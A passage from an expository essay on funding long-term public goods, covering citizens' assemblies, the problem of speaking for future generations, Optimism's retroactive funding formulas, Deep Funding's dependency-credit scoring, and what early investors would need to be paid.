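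The French assembly was unusual because the president, besides promising to pass on its proposals, told the government to draft a law based on them. Lawyers also helped its members write proposals that parliament could adopt. Assemblies elsewhere had weaker backing. In Germany, a civil-society group ran the assembly with no formal link to the government. Pfeffer concludes that politicians' motives matter more than an assembly's design, which weakens the hope that assemblies will free decisions from politicians' short-term thinking.

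Some effects of assemblies may be still to come, since CAST notes that they can influence policy over much longer periods than people expect. *Citizens’ Assemblies and the Climate Emergency*, a World Resources Institute study, finds that climate assemblies have had more influence at the local level, so their prospects seem better in towns than in national politics.

### Guessing what future people will want

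A panel speaking in 1960 for the residents of 2000 might sincerely have asked for a motorway through the city centre, and some cities have since torn theirs down. Setälä calls this misrepresentation, meaning mistaken or biased claims about what future people need. People who don't yet exist can't object when someone misstates their interests, as a living minority can.

Future generations will also disagree among themselves. Some residents in 2060 may want the wetland for flood protection, while others may need the land for housing. A spokesperson who favours one use today can easily present it as what future residents want. Including children doesn't solve the problem, because they don't necessarily care more about distant generations than adults do.

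Setälä distinguishes misrepresentation from negligence, in which people understand future interests well enough but don't give them much weight. Experts and a varied panel can correct some mistaken forecasts. They may do less about negligence, since people who know that a policy will help their successors may still not want to pay for it. A spokesperson for future generations can keep their interests under discussion, as long as the role exists. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations with the power to delay legislation, but the post lasted only one parliamentary term.

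The objection is weaker for needs that are unlikely to change. A panel can predict, without knowing the tastes of 2060, that people will want dry homes and clean water. When it sets criteria for benefits that arrive late, it could therefore give more weight to basic protections than to amenities. It could also favour projects that later residents can adapt or undo.

### Paying for results

Retroactive funding pays people for work that has already proved useful, so judges have less to guess. The team behind Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the idea in 2021 with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. They argued that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. They also hoped that investors would pay for promising work in advance in return for a share of the later reward.

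In Optimism's first funding round, in 2021, selected members divided $1 million among 58 projects, mostly software and other work that supported Ethereum. In the third round, which ended in early 2024, members divided 30 million of the network's own tokens among 501 projects. Nobody could study that many applications closely. A project also needed votes from at least 17 members, so useful work that few of them had heard of could go unfunded.

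In the fourth round, in mid-2024, members stopped scoring individual projects. They chose from a list of metrics, such as the transaction fees an application generated and the number of people who used it, and decided how much each should count. A formula then applied these choices to the data. In simplified form, project p's share of the money was

share(p) = sum over metrics j of w(j) × (p's result on j / all projects' results on j)

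where w(j) is the weight of metric j and the weights add up to 1. If fees had a weight of 60% and users 40%, an application with 20% of the fees and 5% of the users would receive 14% of the money.

This is also a weighted sum, but it uses measurements instead of judges' scores. It treats every project alike and spares members hundreds of separate decisions. But the round covered applications whose use the network could record, and a good tutorial or a careful security review generates no transactions of its own. Projects can also inflate a count by creating fake users, so some metrics included only accounts that seemed to belong to real people.

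In 2025, Optimism had members choose between complete formulas, which then calculated rewards each month. Frequent payments help people who can't wait long for their money, but they also favour benefits that appear within a month. Even a programme that pays after the fact can miss slower benefits if it evaluates the work too soon.

### Passing the credit back

Usage metrics tend to reward the applications people see but not the work underneath them. Deep Funding, which Buterin and others launched in late 2024, tries to share the credit with that work. Most software relies on other software, known as its dependencies, which developers list in machine-readable files. Deep Funding turns these lists into a network and weights each link by the share of a project's credit that belongs to the dependency.

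Suppose an application earns 10,000. It passes 30% to a library it relies on, and the library passes half of that to a smaller tool. The tool receives 1,500, the library keeps 1,500 and the application keeps 7,000. If the tool also supports other projects, it collects a share from each.

The network has far too many links for people to weigh by hand. Instead, anyone can submit a model that proposes all the weights, and jurors check a small sample. A juror compares two dependencies of the same project and says which contributed more, and by how many times. The organisers can then score each model by

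error = sum over comparisons of [log(model's weight for A / model's weight for B) − log(juror's ratio)]²

If a juror thinks A contributed four times as much as B, a model that gives A 30% and B 10% has an error of 0.08, while one that gives them 20% each has an error of 1.92. The model closest to the jurors' judgments gets more influence over how the money is divided. The jurors set the standard without reviewing the whole network, much as Kitch and Shah's evaluators supply judgments from which a model infers a rule.

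This rewards diffuse benefits better than a vote does. A tool that contributes 0.1% of the value of 1,000 projects would earn as much as one whole average project, even if none of its users had heard of it. However, jurors still have to recognise a dependency's value when they compare it with another, and a model that matches their answers will repeat their oversights across thousands of links they never checked. Developers could also split one tool into several, or persuade friends to add needless dependencies, to collect more credit.

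### Who pays in the meantime

Someone has to build the wetland before anyone can reward it. Suppose it costs 30,000 now and saves the town 10,000 a year from year 11. An investor pays for it in return for a reward from the town's fund. The reward has to cover both the wait and the risk of not being paid:

reward needed = cost × (1 + r)^t / chance of being paid

Here r is the yearly return the investor wants and t is the number of years until payment.

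| Year of payment | Savings so far | Reward needed (5% return, certain payment) | Reward needed (8% return, 50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50,000 | about 62,000 | about 190,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | about 80,000 | about 280,000 |
| 30 | 200,000 | about 130,000 | about 604,000 |

A patient investor who trusts the fund could accept a reward in year 20 that is smaller than what the wetland has saved the town by then. An investor who doubts the fund would need far more than those savings, and the gap grows the longer the town waits to pay. If the town pays early to keep the reward affordable, its judges have to forecast most of the benefits, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

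The fund must also still exist in year 20, and its managers then must keep their predecessors' promise. A town could put the money in a trust at the start, but then it would have to give up other projects now, just as if it had paid for the wetland directly.

Many people can't find an investor. Software developers with well-paid jobs can write a useful tool in the evenings and hope for a reward, but a residents' association in a poor district can't dig a wetland without money up front. Paying only for success also means that sensible attempts that fail earn nothing. If one in ten projects of a certain kind succeeds, the reward for success must be at least ten times a project's cost for the work to be worth attempting. An advance grant with a smaller bonus for results would spread the risk, but someone would still have to choose who gets the advance.

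### Benefits that leave no trace

Deep Funding can trace credit through software because developers record what they use. No comparable record shows how a wetland helped keep a street dry, how a teacher contributed to an important program that a pupil wrote 20 years later, or how an engineer talked colleagues out of a dangerous design. Preventing harm is especially hard to reward because, when it succeeds, there is no harmful event to point to.

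Waiting therefore helps most when a benefit is slow but easy to measure and attribute, and much less when it is diffuse and nobody records it. A town could create part of the missing record by measuring flood levels for several years before it digs the wetland, and by taking the same measurements in a similar valley without one. It would have to pay for the gauges long before it knew whether there was any benefit to reward.
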